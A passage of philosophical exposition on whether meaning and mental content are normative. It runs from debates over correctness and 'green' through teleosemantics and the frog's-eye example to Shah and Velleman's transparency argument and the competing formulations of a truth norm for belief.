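This disagreement is a bigger problem for the normativist, who set out to derive an obligation from something that everyone accepts. If everyone accepts it only on the non-normative reading, the derivation fails. The encyclopedia adds that exactly the same applications of "green" are correct on both readings. A theory of what "green" means can therefore use either, and the normativist has to explain why it needs the normative one. These points show that the normativist's first step doesn't establish an obligation to apply words truly, though there may still be one.

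Some normativists agree that truth conditions only sort the cases where a content is true from those where it is false. García-Carpintero, in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*, compares three acts with the same content: asserting that there are green apples in the kitchen, ordering someone to bring this about, and making it part of a story. If there are no green apples there, the assertion is incorrect, but the order may still have been a good one and there need be nothing wrong with the story. García-Carpintero infers that the content alone gives nobody a reason to do anything, and that the norm comes from the act of asserting. He favours Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert only what one knows. He thinks we feel that we ought to apply "green" only to green things because we normally use declarative sentences to make assertions. Glüer and Wikforss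 can accept this, since they deny only that the norm belongs to meaning.

### The right notes

A subtler defence of the argument relies on Gideon Rosen's distinction between correctness and the feature that makes something correct. Suppose a pianist plays the *Moonlight Sonata*. Her performance is correct because she plays certain notes in a certain order. But to call it correct is to say not just that she played those notes, but that her performance has whatever feature makes performances of that piece correct. Similarly, what makes it correct to call a leaf "green" may simply be that the leaf is green. That fact may not be normative, but according to Whiting and others, the further property of being correct can still be normative.

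Rosen's distinction blocks the argument that because truth is not normative, correctness isn't either. But according to the encyclopedia, the original question then comes up again for correctness itself. Suppose an actress playing a hopeless pianist in a film hits wrong notes on purpose. Her performance is incorrect by the standard of the score, yet she is doing just what she ought to do. To call her playing incorrect is to compare it with the score, and whether she has any reason to match the score depends on what she is trying to do. So Rosen's distinction shows that "correct" and "true" can pick out different properties, but not that correctness implies an ought.

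Boghossian came to a similar view in a later essay, where he conceded that "correct" may just mean "true" in such claims and that he had underestimated this point in 1989. More recently, in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, he has taken a middle position, on which correctness is evaluative but not prescriptive. If misleading forecasts convince Ana that it will rain, she has believed what she ought to, given her evidence. But Boghossian thinks that something has still gone wrong with her belief, and that we say so when we call it incorrect.

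This is plausible for beliefs but less so for sentences and their contents, since a false sentence in a novel isn't defective. The evaluation again seems to depend on what someone is doing with the content.

### Misusing a word

Some normativists, including Alan Millar, think that the meaning of a word obliges us to use it in keeping with that meaning, which is different from using it to say something true. Whiting presents two of their cases. Mike sees a female fox, takes it for a male cat, and calls it a "vixen". What he says is true, but he seems to have misused the word. Bekki sees a male cat, takes it for a female fox, and calls it a "vixen". What she says is false, but she seems to have used the word properly.

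Whiting argues that such cases don't reveal a second kind of obligation. If Mike meant to say that the animal was a male cat, he failed to do what he intended, which is an ordinary practical failure. To explain Bekki's case, Whiting describes Harry, a chess player with dust in his eye who mistakes a rook for a bishop and moves it diagonally. Harry broke the rule about rooks, though we may not blame him, and his mistake doesn't show that the rule is about what players *believe* to be rooks. In the same way, Bekki broke the rule for "vixen" because she was wrong about the animal.

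The comparison shows that a normativist can explain both cases with a single rule about truth, but not that such a rule exists. Chess has a rulebook that forbids moving a rook diagonally, whereas philosophers still dispute whether "vixen" has anything more than a condition for true application.

### From words to thoughts

The argument about "green" concerns language. The version that matters for minds would begin with concepts:

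1. The concept green applies to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
2. So a thinker ought to use the concept only in certain ways.

Here the gap is wider, because the premise isn't about anything a person does. A speaker applies a word, but a concept "applies" to a leaf only in the sense that the leaf falls under it. There is also no obvious way to misuse a concept. Someone who thinks that "arcane" means ancient misuses the word. But if she reasons throughout as though she had the concept ancient, it seems she has that concept and isn't misusing the concept arcane.

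Anyone arguing from concepts to norms must therefore explain what people do with concepts when they believe, want or fear something, and not every such attitude supports the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* gives the example of someone who wants to smoke a particular brand of cigar. Smoking that brand accords with his desire and smoking another does not, but it doesn't follow that he ought to smoke anything.

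So normativists usually turn to belief. In 2003 Boghossian argued that beliefs are by nature subject to a norm of truth (though philosophers disagree over how to state it). He also argued that nobody can understand what a content is without understanding the role contents play in belief. If both claims are right, content is normative because belief is.

The second claim is doubtful. Boghossian supported it by arguing that no one can have the concept of desire without the concept of belief, but there is evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire the concept of desire first. Jeff Speaks further objected in 2009 that if belief is normative, that already explains why contents seem normative, so we need not suppose that they are. Boghossian now also attributes the norms to attitudes rather than to contents, pointing out that the same contents occur in desires and hopes, to which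 different norms apply, if any do.

Allan Gibbard, who has debated the question with Boghossian for decades, tries to derive an ought directly from meaning. He thinks it follows from the meaning of "nothing" that one ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white. He means an ideal ought, which ignores the costs of believing something and the limits of our reasoning, so it would hold even if a demon threatened to blow up the world unless you believed both things.

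Boghossian replies that the example concerns beliefs, not words. Gibbard can connect the two by treating a belief as the acceptance of a sentence in one's own language, but infants and many animals seem to have beliefs without language. Even adults form many beliefs just by looking around a room, without accepting any sentences. Boghossian thinks a norm on belief explains the example just as well, namely that one ought to believe what one has undefeated evidence for.

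### What gives a norm its force

The discussion so far has been about what a speaker or thinker ought to do. Davidson was more concerned with what an interpreter can attribute to someone, but in 1974 he too wrote of an "irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude". Schroeder, in *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative*, argues that philosophers who take Davidson's theory to be normative are confused. His argument depends on distinguishing a norm's scheme for sorting things, like the dress code that the anthropologist borrows, from its force-maker, which is whatever makes it true that people ought to comply.

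This applies to Ana's interpretation of the farmer who says "dorvu". She uses standards of rationality to sort possible interpretations, accepting the one on which he reports rain when it rains and rejecting the one on which he thinks the sun is shining. She doesn't need to assume that he *ought* to be consistent or right. If no interpretation met the standards, she would conclude that he had no attitudes, not that he had done something wrong. The principle of charity gives her only a scheme for sorting interpretations. Glüer and Wikforss similarly hold that charity determines what it is to have contentful states but has no implications for what anyone should think.

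Davidson's defenders might say that Ana, at least, ought to be charitable. But this is only because she wants to understand the farmer, just as someone who wants to measure a rod ought to hold the ruler straight.

They might also say that rationality differs from a dress code, because a person who notices a contradiction in her beliefs has a reason to remove it even if nobody has laid down a rule. Perhaps the standards of rationality carry their own force. But philosophers disagree about whether we always have reason to be rational, and Davidson's account of interpretation does not settle the matter. Papineau holds that we ought to judge in certain ways in order to reach the truth, and that these oughts get their force from independent moral or personal reasons for valuing truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing a 2001 work, lists Davidson himself among the philosophers who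 deny that the value of truth comes from the nature of belief.

Schroeder seems to be right on this point. A follower of Davidson who wants norms with force has to add something to the theory, and Schroeder ends his paper by sketching a possible normative version.

### Can a constitutive principle be a norm?

Glüer and Wikforss go further, since they hold that a constitutive principle *cannot* also be a prescription. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

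1. If someone ought to obey a principle, it must be possible for her to violate it.
2. If a principle constitutes a kind of mental state, then nothing that violates it is a state of that kind.
3. So nobody can have states of that kind while violating the principle.
4. So the principle is not one that people with such states ought to obey.

The first premise is plausible for prescriptions, though somewhat controversial according to the encyclopedia. The second may seem too strict. Someone who understands "if" will generally infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p", but she may fail to when she is distracted or the sentences are very long. Glüer and Wikforss accept that such exceptions occur but deny that they are violations. If understanding "if" requires only that one generally makes the inference, a distracted person who misses it once still meets the requirement.

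García-Carpintero agrees with them about this but thinks normativists needn't worry. He has in mind general norms, such as a rule that one must assert only what is true. Only a few of the assertions this rule covers help to fix what a word means. Perhaps nobody could mean circular by "circular" while refusing to apply it to obviously round plates in good light, but someone can easily apply it mistakenly to a distant oval pond. This violates the rule in a case that doesn't help to fix the word's meaning, and García-Carpintero thinks such violations are enough for the rule to be a genuine norm.

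He also argues that a rule's being constitutive of something does not by itself give anyone a reason to act. Suppose some friends who play rummy disagree about whether a player may lay down several combinations of cards in one turn or only one. Each version of the rule defines a possible game, but at most one is in force at their table. García-Carpintero calls rules normative in the weak sense if they define an activity in terms of what is required or allowed, and in the strong sense if they also give actual people reasons to act. What brings the rules of a card game into force, in his view, is a convention among the players. For promises and assertions, he thinks the explanation also involves people's sensitivity to moral norms. (Critics ask whether people can accept a rule for thinking without already having thoughts, which would start a regress.)

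In García-Carpintero's rummy example, as in Schroeder's account of norms, something must be added to a scheme before anyone is obliged to follow it. García-Carpintero thinks we can say what must be added for assertion and judgement.

His reply to Glüer and Wikforss can be adapted to Davidson. No believer can violate the principle that a believer's attitudes must be *mostly* coherent. But Ana can violate the principle that she should not contradict herself, and she probably does so regularly. So the first principle could be constitutive of belief while the second is a norm for believers. However, the first doesn't explain why the second is a norm. Similarly, a crowd is a queue only if most of the people in it are standing in line, but pushing in is wrong because it is unfair to the people who were there first, not because of the definition of a queue.

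## Whether norms of thought can be part of nature, 1999 onward

If a way of sorting beliefs becomes a norm only when something gives people a reason to comply, what gives them that reason? The question is pressing for naturalists, who hold roughly that everything, including minds, belongs to the world that natural scientists study. Laurier observes that naturalists have mostly rejected normativism, while their opponents have mostly accepted it.

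### Three worries

There are three reasons to suspect that normativism and naturalism conflict.

1. Nobody can derive an "ought" from facts about what is the case. Suppose we had a complete physical description of Ana, her past and her surroundings. If "Ana believes that it will rain" implies that she ought to do or think something, then the description could not imply that she has this belief. Her having it would seem to be a further fact.
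2. Normative facts don't seem to cause anything. Ana's belief leads her to take an umbrella because it is a belief about rain. If its being about rain consists partly in what she ought to think, then a fact about what she ought to think helps to move her arm.
3. Scientists shouldn't need values to find out what people think. This was Rey's objection to normativism.

The first worry goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore. Moore used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of defining "good" in purely descriptive terms. Jacob (2001) explains in *Is meaning intrinsically normative?* that if meaning is irreducibly normative, anyone who tries to explain it in non-semantic terms makes a similar mistake.

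This worry arises most directly for normativists who think that attributions of belief imply oughts. Laurier's weaker version requires only that such attributions involve a normative concept, but he doubts that this avoids the problem. The sentence "If Ana ought to take an umbrella, she will need a bigger bag" doesn't imply that she ought to take one, but to explain what would make it true, we still have to explain what it is for someone to be under an obligation. He also thinks it is too early to declare a conflict, because moral philosophers still disagree about whether moral facts could be natural facts.

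The worry about causes affects only content-determining norms. A promise can lead the person who hears it to expect something even if the duty it creates causes nothing. Similarly, content-engendered norms could follow from a belief without causing any of its effects. As for values, a normativist who holds only that false beliefs are bad can leave that judgement out of psychology, but McDowell can't, since he thinks we explain people by seeing what they do as reasonable.

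### What the frog's eye is for

All three worries would be easier to answer if mental states were "supposed to" match the world as a plain matter of biology. In 1984 Ruth Millikan and David Papineau separately proposed that they are, and Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed related theories. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics.

Teleosemantics relies on the idea of a selected function, which is the effect that led natural selection to favour a trait in earlier generations. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but their function is to pump, because that is what helped animals with hearts survive. Jacob points out that a heart that stops pumping is still a heart, whereas a planet that stopped orbiting the Sun would no longer be a planet of the solar system. A state represents whatever it has the selected function of indicating, and it can misrepresent because a thing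 can have a function without performing it.

The standard example is the frog, which snaps at flies but also at small dark pellets thrown past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that certain nerve fibres in the frog's eye respond when a small dark object moves across its view. If this signal were about whatever sets it off, it would be about flies or pellets, and the frog could never be wrong. But only flies explain why the signal helped earlier frogs survive, so a teleosemanticist can say that it is about flies and that the frog misrepresents the pellet.

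This frog is working properly, but its signal fails to do its job because the surroundings are unsuitable, much as a healthy heart can't maintain circulation if the animal has lost too much blood. A frog with a damaged nerve might produce the same signal when nothing is moving, which would be a malfunction.

There is a difficulty, however. In the ponds where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were mostly flies, and flies were food. The signal helped frogs by indicating all of these at once. Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection therefore can't settle which of them it is about, since a frog that catches a fly is equally well fed however we describe its target. The candidates disagree about when the frog makes a mistake:

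| What the signal is about | Snapping at a pellet | Snapping at a small, edible beetle | Snapping at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Mistake | Mistake | No mistake |
| Food | Mistake | No mistake | Mistake |
| A small dark moving thing | No mistake | No mistake | No mistake |

Millikan says the frog's signal represents food, because she looks at what uses the signal. Snapping and swallowing help the frog only when there is food in front of it. Neander says the signal represents a small dark moving thing, because she looks at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to, which biologists describe in terms of size, shade and movement. On her view the frog does not misrepresent the pellet, since it misrepresents something only if its visual system malfunctions. Papineau describes the same division among theories of human belief. Some theories identify a belief's content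 by the conditions that typically produce it, and others by the conditions under which acting on it would satisfy our desires. His own theory is of the second kind.

The frog is a hard case partly because it does only one thing with its signal. Ana can think that something is a fly without thinking that it is food, and she will swat it rather than eat it. Such differences give a teleosemanticist more evidence for choosing between contents, though they don't guarantee that one content will always be best.

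### Is "supposed to" in biology a norm?

Millikan thinks her theory brings norms into nature. Papineau, who accepts a similar theory of content, disagrees. He says a norm must imply something about what ought to be done. Human knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to hit people with them. Similarly, Papineau holds that our beliefs evolved to match the facts, but he thinks nothing follows from this about what we ought to believe.

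Jacob defends biological norms against another objection, that people must be able to break a norm knowingly. Ana could decide to call a horse a "sheep", but when she hears hooves on the road, she can't decide to take the sound for that of a sheep. She can only do so by mistake. Jacob replies that some norms don't need anyone to recognise them. A pocket calculator ought to display the correct sum of any two numbers, although it has no awareness or desires. A critic could trace this norm to the calculator's designers, so Jacob turns to hearts, which nobody designed.

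An analogy with hearts helps the normativist answer Glüer and Wikforss's claim that nobody can violate a constitutive principle. An organ needs only the function of pumping to be a heart, so a heart that fails to pump is still a heart. If beliefs are like hearts, being supposed to be true could be part of what makes a state a belief, and false beliefs would still be beliefs.

But a heart is supposed to pump only in a weak sense. We can derive this sense from facts about the heart's ancestors, which avoids the first worry, but only because it gives no one a reason to do anything. If beliefs are supposed to be true only in this sense, anti-normativists can agree, because what they denied was that anybody *ought* to believe truly just because of what belief is.

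### Papineau on why we ought to seek the truth

Papineau accepts that there are truths about how we ought to form our beliefs. *Normativity and Judgement* argues that they all come from moral or personal values, and that truth in itself is as descriptive as the speed of a car. If you want the truth, you ought to observe carefully and reason validly, because these methods tend to produce true beliefs, just as you ought to tune your car well if you want it to go fast. We also want our methods to give useful answers with reasonable effort, so spending a month counting the blades of grass in a garden would be a waste of time even if the count were correct.

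To test this view, Papineau imagines people who would rather not know the truth. An elderly man realises that he would be upset to learn how likely he is to get cancer, so he avoids any evidence that might spoil his optimism. An adolescent has heard that people with an inflated opinion of themselves are happier and more successful, so he looks for evidence that will make him think too well of himself. Papineau sees nothing wrong with what they do. He thinks they may have no duty to seek the truth at all, not just a duty that their happiness outweighs.

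Everyone has some reason to want true beliefs when those beliefs affect what they do, since they need them to get what they want. This reason may not extend to the elderly man's beliefs about cancer, because he may be unable to do anything about it. It is also unclear whether every falsehood matters morally. Papineau asks whether it would be morally bad if musicologists were wrong about who played the drums at Elvis Presley's first session for Sun Records.

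He concedes that a determined normativist can insist that the elderly man violates a special norm of judgement, distinct from any moral or personal one. But that normativist must then explain why anyone should care about the norm. There would also be too many norms. Davidson's view, for example, would include both a basic norm that beliefs ought to fit the evidence and a derived norm that they ought to fit the evidence if we value truth, and the derived norm seems to be all we need.

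Papineau acknowledges that his argument depends on our being able to explain what beliefs are about without mentioning norms. If we can, norms can come in later, when people come to value truth. His account of norms is therefore only as secure as teleosemantics or one of its non-normative rivals, and Fodor's problem about the frog matters here too.

Dretske defended a similar position in *Norms, History, and the Constitution of the Mental* (2000). Jacob reports that Dretske compared killing with murder. There could be no murders without moral or legal norms, but there could still be killings. Killing is often wrong, but it consists only in one creature causing another's death. Dretske thought that having a meaning or content is like killing in this respect, so we can have reasons to care about truth even though truth isn't normative.

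Jacob finds the comparison misleading. A killing only sometimes has normative consequences, whereas a concept always has correct and incorrect applications. Whether an application is correct doesn't depend on what the thinker wants, either. If Ana hears barking in the street, she will think that there is a dog outside whether she wants to or not. If the noise is actually from a neighbour's television, she has applied her concept incorrectly, even if she prefers false beliefs. Dretske could accept all this. For him, calling her thought incorrect means only that it is false, which has nothing to do with her desires. He thinks her desires matter to whether she has any reason to avoid such thoughts.

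### Tanney's reply

Julia Tanney responded to Papineau in *Normativity and Thought*, which appeared alongside his paper. She argues that he misidentifies the source of the norms of thought. Suppose Ana gives up horoscopes because she wants the truth. Her desire explains this only if she has come to believe that horoscopes are unreliable, and only if we take that belief, like any other, to aim at truth. If that aim depended on another desire, we would need another belief to explain how that desire had its effect, and so on. Tanney concludes that we already assume beliefs aim at truth whenever we explain people by their reasons, so this aim doesn't come from people's desires.

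Even the elderly man fits this pattern. He avoids his doctor because he believes he would hear bad news, and his plan will work only if that belief is true. Tanney accepts that people can avoid the truth in special cases like this one, but only if they are mostly trying to get things right.

This doesn't refute Papineau, because he never claimed that our desires connect our beliefs with the truth. He thinks natural selection made that connection, and that our desires explain only why we *ought* to seek the truth. The regress would be a problem for him if "aiming at truth" already implied an ought, but he and Tanney disagree about whether it does. She accepts his conditional claim but doesn't think anyone can explain content without norms.

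One of Tanney's reasons concerns what she calls internal error. A baseball player who drops an easy catch has made an error but is still playing baseball, just as someone who reasons badly is still thinking. She argues that we lose this kind of error when we try to replace norms with natural laws. This is a good objection to treating thinking like planetary motion, but it is less effective against a biological theory. A heart that fails to pump is still a heart, so selected functions already allow for something very like internal error.

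Tanney's other reason is harder for a teleosemanticist to accommodate. We sometimes distinguish a person who makes a legal move in a game by accident from one who makes it *because* it is legal, usually by asking whether she could appeal to the rules to justify it. More generally, Tanney thinks that people's own views of their reasons shape what they do, and nothing about the frog's signal resembles this. For example, we want to hear that someone loves us partly because a person who thinks he is in love will plan and act differently from one who loves without admitting it.

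A psychologist could study how people's views of themselves affect what they do, but Tanney doubts that this could explain what rational agency is. The explanation would be circular, she thinks, because the ability to see oneself as acting for reasons is already part of rational agency. She also objects to the label "non-naturalist". Like McDowell with his idea of second nature, she thinks that norms belong to nature, and that her opponents are wrong to expect everything in nature to be intelligible from a standpoint that leaves out human sensibilities.

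### Jarvis on what beliefs are for

*Norms of Intentionality* (Jarvis 2012) offers another way to keep norms without a special realm of facts. It attaches the norms to beliefs rather than to believers, by comparing mental states with maps and plans.

Jarvis imagines that Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory and gets some of the streets wrong. José, a city planner, draws a plan for rebuilding the city, and by coincidence the two drawings are identical. Where they differ from the actual city, Joe's drawing is mistaken but José's isn't, because José's shows how he wants the city to be. Since the drawings look the same and both depend causally on what Eugene is like, Jarvis concludes that one is a map and the other a plan because of what each is for. He thinks that beliefs are like maps in this respect, and desires like plans.

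Jarvis next argues that having a purpose is normative. A plastic spoon and a broken mousetrap are both useless for catching mice, but only the mousetrap is defective. On this view, to be a mousetrap is to be something that ought to catch mice, even if the world would be better without mousetraps. Similarly, for Ana to believe that it will rain is partly for her to be in a state that ought to exist only if it will rain.

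Jarvis uses this against an example of Dretske's. Dretske said that an arrow on a sign may or may not point to Chicago, but that apart from our purposes there is nothing right or wrong about where it points. Jarvis replies that a line drawn through the arrow might pass through both Chicago and Milwaukee, so we need to know what the arrow is for to settle which city the sign is about, and therefore whether it is accurate.

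On this account, a norm of belief is a standard for how beliefs ought to be, and it doesn't require Ana to do anything. A true belief is as it ought to be even if she had terrible reasons for it, just as a map can be accurate even if the mapmaker was guessing. So it is no objection to the account that people can't choose their beliefs or are sometimes better off with false ones.

Jarvis offers a test for whether these are really norms. "If you want to harass the neighbours, you ought to play loud music" is a fake norm, because we can replace it with "Loud music is an effective way to harass the neighbours" and lose nothing. Jarvis thinks that "This mousetrap ought to catch mice" passes the test, since anyone who says it is applying a standard to the trap, not just comparing the trap with one. This is not obvious, because "Somebody made this to catch mice, and it doesn't" seems to describe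 a broken mousetrap perfectly well.

Jarvis would answer that a thing's purpose can differ from what anyone intended. People might rub themselves with a substance to appease their gods, and keep up the custom because, unknown to them, the substance kills bacteria and prevents disease. Killing bacteria may then be a purpose of the substance. But this explanation of why the custom has lasted doesn't contain an "ought" either.

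Jarvis also addresses the worry about causes, arguing that a Coke machine dispenses Coke partly because it ought to, since its builders took account of what such machines ought to do. But the builders' *belief* that it ought to dispense Coke would be enough to explain why it does, and evolved beliefs had no builders. The history that gave our beliefs their purpose explains why they are often true, and a naturalist already accepts that history as a cause.

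Unlike Millikan, Jarvis doubts that things get their purposes from a history of selection. He describes Sally, who hates her family but has persuaded herself that she loves them. One year she happens to have too much work to go home for the holidays. She gets a lot done, avoids her parents and feels better, and working through the holidays becomes a habit. Jarvis finds it plausible that this behaviour served to keep her away from her family even the first time, when it had no history. He suggests that something has a purpose when it lasts because it promotes some real or perceived good. This makes purposes more clearly normative, but it also strengthens Rey's objection, because a psychologist might have to decide what is good for Ana in order to find out what her belief is for, and so what it is about.

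### Gibbard's normative concept and natural property

Allan Gibbard starts from what we do when we make normative judgements. As an expressivist, he thinks these judgements express attitudes rather than report a special kind of fact. On his view, when Ana's sister says that Ana ought to take an umbrella, she is expressing something like a plan to take one if she were in Ana's situation.

In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard extends this to judgements about meaning. To think that Ana means addition by "plus" is, roughly, to think that she ought to accept certain sentences, such as "68 plus 57 is 125". So the *concept* of meaning is normative. But two concepts can pick out a single property, as the concepts of water and of H₂O do. Gibbard holds that the concept of meaning picks out a natural property, perhaps a complicated pattern in how Ana is disposed to use the word.

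If he is right, no one can derive a judgement about meaning from a description of Ana's dispositions, because the judgement expresses a plan and the description doesn't. But the difference is between two ways of thinking, and we needn't suppose that there is an extra fact beyond the natural ones. The worry about causes also disappears, since the natural property can do all the causing.

Treating claims about meaning as prescriptions raises difficulties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex Byrne objects that perhaps people ought to apply "green" only to green things for religious reasons, in which case the ought wouldn't reveal what the word means. Gibbard's ideal ought may be enough to exclude such reasons. The encyclopedia also raises the question of how claims about meaning could serve in inferences if they lacked descriptive content. Someone who says "If 'vert' means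 green, this label is wrong" draws a conclusion from a supposition about meaning, without prescribing any use of "vert". Expressivists face the same question about moral claims and have worked on it for decades. Gibbard also explains norms in terms of plans, which are themselves mental states with contents, so he too is open to a charge of circularity.

### Which worries remain

The worry about deriving an "ought" remains for normativists who hold that a belief, just by being a belief, gives people reasons that don't depend on anything they value. Neither selected functions nor the purposes Jarvis describes provide such reasons. Papineau's account also has a gap. He had assumed that if you want your car to go fast, and it will go fast only if you tune it, then it follows that you ought to tune it. John Broome convinced him that it doesn't. We can say only that you ought to tune it *if* you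 want it to go fast. Even when you do want that, we can't drop the "if" and conclude that you ought to tune it. Papineau admits that he hasn't explained this remaining conditional "ought", but the problem isn't specific to minds, since it also arises for cars.

The worry about causes now seems the least serious. It applies only to those who think that beliefs get their contents from basic normative facts, which nothing natural explains. A normativist can avoid it by holding that natural facts determine content, as teleosemanticists and Gibbard do.

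The worry about values is the hardest to answer, although Papineau deals with part of it. He accepts that assertion depends on a rule against saying what is false, but he thinks speakers only have to accept this rule, whether or not they are right to. A scientist can report that people disapprove of false assertions without disapproving of them herself, just as she can report that they disapprove of split infinitives. But this doesn't address the claim Davidson and McDowell cared about most, that we can find out what Ana believes only by asking what it would be reasonable for her to believe. If they are right, a psychologist has to use standards of rationality as well as describe other people's. Gibbard's view doesn't remove this difficulty either, because a psychologist who says what Ana means would be expressing a plan of her own.

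## Which standards belief, desire and intention answer to, 2002 onward

Even if nature has room for norms, normativists still have to say which norms apply to which mental states. Most begin with belief and truth. William James wrote in 1896 that anyone who wants knowledge has two duties, to know the truth and to avoid error. *Belief and Normativity* (Engel 2007) quotes his remark that these are "separable laws". A person could avoid all error by believing nothing, or believe every truth by believing everything, falsehoods included. Much of the recent debate is about how to combine the two duties in one norm, and whether there is any such norm.

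### Asking whether to believe it

Wedgwood argued in 2002 that the common saying that belief aims at truth is a metaphor for the norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, he compared this norm with the rules of a game. Being subject to the truth norm is part of what it is to believe something, just as being subject to the rules of chess is part of what it is to play chess.

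An anti-normativist can accept that true beliefs are correct by taking "correct" to mean just "true". Nishi Shah tried to show that this leaves something unexplained. Suppose Ana hears a forecast of rain and wonders whether to believe it. She immediately finds herself asking whether it will rain, and once she has answered that, there is nothing left to decide. Shah calls this transparency. Assuming isn't transparent in this way, because Ana can conclude that it probably won't rain and still wonder whether to assume that it will when she plans a picnic.

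Shah (2003), in *How Truth Governs Belief*, argues that truth can't be an optional goal of belief. If it were, someone who found out that it will rain would have to remind herself that it is good to believe truths before concluding that she should believe it will rain, and nobody reasons like this.

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, accept that belief by its nature responds to evidence, so that evidence tends to produce beliefs and contrary evidence tends to remove them. But they think this can't fully explain transparency. If a state had to respond only to evidence to count as a belief, wishful thinking would be impossible. A father who sees a black sky and persuades himself that it won't rain on his daughter's wedding would not really believe it. If evidence need only be one influence among several, then someone consciously considering what to believe should be able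 to weigh the forecast against how pleasant it would be to expect sunshine, which people can't do.

Shah and Velleman's solution is that the *concept* of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Ana has to use this concept to ask whether to believe something, so she is already applying the standard. The father never asked himself what to believe, so his wish could influence him without his noticing.

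They also use the standard to distinguish beliefs from hypotheses. Someone adds up a long column of figures and gets 1,234. She thinks this is the total, but says she won't believe it until she has checked. According to Shah and Velleman, she is holding her answer to a more lenient norm, since it is permissible to hold a false hypothesis while testing it. In some cases they think no fact settles which norm applies. A philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as his adversary may have to decide whether to treat this as a belief or as a fantasy that spurs him on. They conclude, much as Gibbard does about meaning, that calling a state a belief partly expresses one's acceptance of a norm. (Shah later took a realist view instead, according to the seminar notes *Truth as the Standard of Correctness for Belief* (2011).)

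This interpretation involves a concession to Rey. Shah and Velleman suspect that psychologists who study belief are studying what the concept describes, a state of taking something to be true that responds to evidence. If so, psychologists can do their work without the concept's normative part.

### Whether transparency needs a norm

Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, object that Ana may not obey the truth norm even if she takes it to apply to her. People often fail to do what they think they ought to do, because they are weak-willed or depressed. Shah and Velleman's explanation therefore needs a much closer link between accepting a norm and following it than most moral philosophers would allow.

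They could allow exceptions, as Engel does. But then deliberation is only generally transparent, and Cowie and Greenberg point out that a general tendency needs no norm to explain it. We would expect it if beliefs respond mainly to evidence.

Perhaps belief is instead a special case because nobody can believe something while judging the belief incorrect. Cowie and Greenberg reply that Hume judged that he had no reason to believe in an external world but couldn't help believing in it. Shah and Velleman themselves describe an air passenger who concludes that her plane won't crash but goes on believing that it will. They could say that her deliberation was still transparent, since she considered only whether the plane would crash, and that her belief failed to follow her conclusion only afterwards. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why accepting a norm should have limited her deliberation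 to that question.

The seminar notes include a related point about chess. Whether a bishop move is correct doesn't settle whether a player should make it. Other moves may be correct too, or she may have a good reason to break the rules just this once.

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, who raised the problem about motivation in 2006, explains transparency without the norm. On his view, anyone who deliberates about whether to believe something has adopted the aim of getting the answer right. Similarly, someone looking for the shortest route home ignores the scenery, though no norm forbids her to think about it. He argues (2014) that the debate wrongly assumes that transparency must come from the concept of belief.

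Not all belief fits this picture of someone pursuing an aim. Vermaire (2024), published in *Noûs* in 2025, argues against the popular idea that we make inferences in pursuit of truth. His example is Winifred, who concludes from things she already believes that she can't buy gin today. Shah and Velleman similarly observe that we form many beliefs just by perceiving things, without any goal. But Steglich-Petersen's explanation needs to cover only deliberation, because that is where transparency occurs. If it works there, an anti-normativist can accept everything Shah noticed.

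### Four ways to state the norm

Even if there is a truth norm, normativists have found it surprisingly hard to state. The table applies four versions of it to Ana's belief that it will rain.

| The norm | If it will rain | If it won't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ana ought to believe it if and only if it will rain | She ought to believe it | She has no duty to believe it |
| If it won't rain, it is not the case that Ana ought to believe it | Nothing follows | She has no duty to believe it |
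| Ana ought to see to it that she believes it only if it will rain | She complies whether or not she believes it | She ought not to believe it |
| Ana may believe it if and only if it will rain | She may believe it | She ought not to believe it |

The version in the first row is too demanding because it applies to every truth. Ana would have to believe every entry in every telephone directory, along with truths too complicated for any human to grasp. The version is also too lenient because it doesn't forbid false beliefs. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi pointed out in 2007 that having no duty to believe something is different from having a duty not to believe it. A guest who has no duty to wear a tie, for example, may still wear one.

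Boghossian proposed in 2003 that one ought to believe something *only if* it is true. This removes the duty to believe every truth, but the sentence is ambiguous. In the second row the "ought" takes narrow scope, so the norm forbids nothing. In the third row it takes wide scope and the norm does forbid error. Ana can't change the weather, so on a dry day she can comply only by not believing that it will rain. But this version has an odd result when she can change the facts. If she wrongly believes that she will be late for work, she could comply by dawdling until she is late.

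Whiting favours the version in the fourth row, which permits Ana to believe any truth without requiring her to, and forbids her to believe anything false. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, thinks this is a perfectly good way to state the norm, but denies that we are subject to it.

But a permission may be too weak. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue that this is the only plausible version of the norm and that it can't explain transparency. If Ana concludes that it won't rain, the norm forbids her to believe that it will. But if she concludes that it will rain, the norm only permits her to believe it. Whether to use that permission should then be a further question, and Shah observed that there is no further question. So the main argument for a truth norm, that it explains transparency, doesn't support the version that is easiest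 to defend.

### A truth that nobody can believe

Bykvist and Hattiangadi also produced a puzzle about truths they call blind spots. Consider this sentence:

- It is raining and nobody believes that it is.

The sentence could easily be true, for instance if a shower starts at four in the morning while everyone nearby is asleep. According to the first version of the norm, Ana then ought to believe it. But to believe the whole sentence, she would have to believe that it is raining. Somebody would then believe that it is raining, which would make the sentence false, so Ana can't do what the norm requires.

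Whiting's version avoids the impossible duty but leaves Ana with a permission she can never use. She may believe the sentence while it is true, but believing it makes it false, and then she may no longer believe it. The norm is like a rule that visitors may be in a room only while it is empty. This is peculiar, but it doesn't force Ana to break a rule, because she doesn't have to use the permission.

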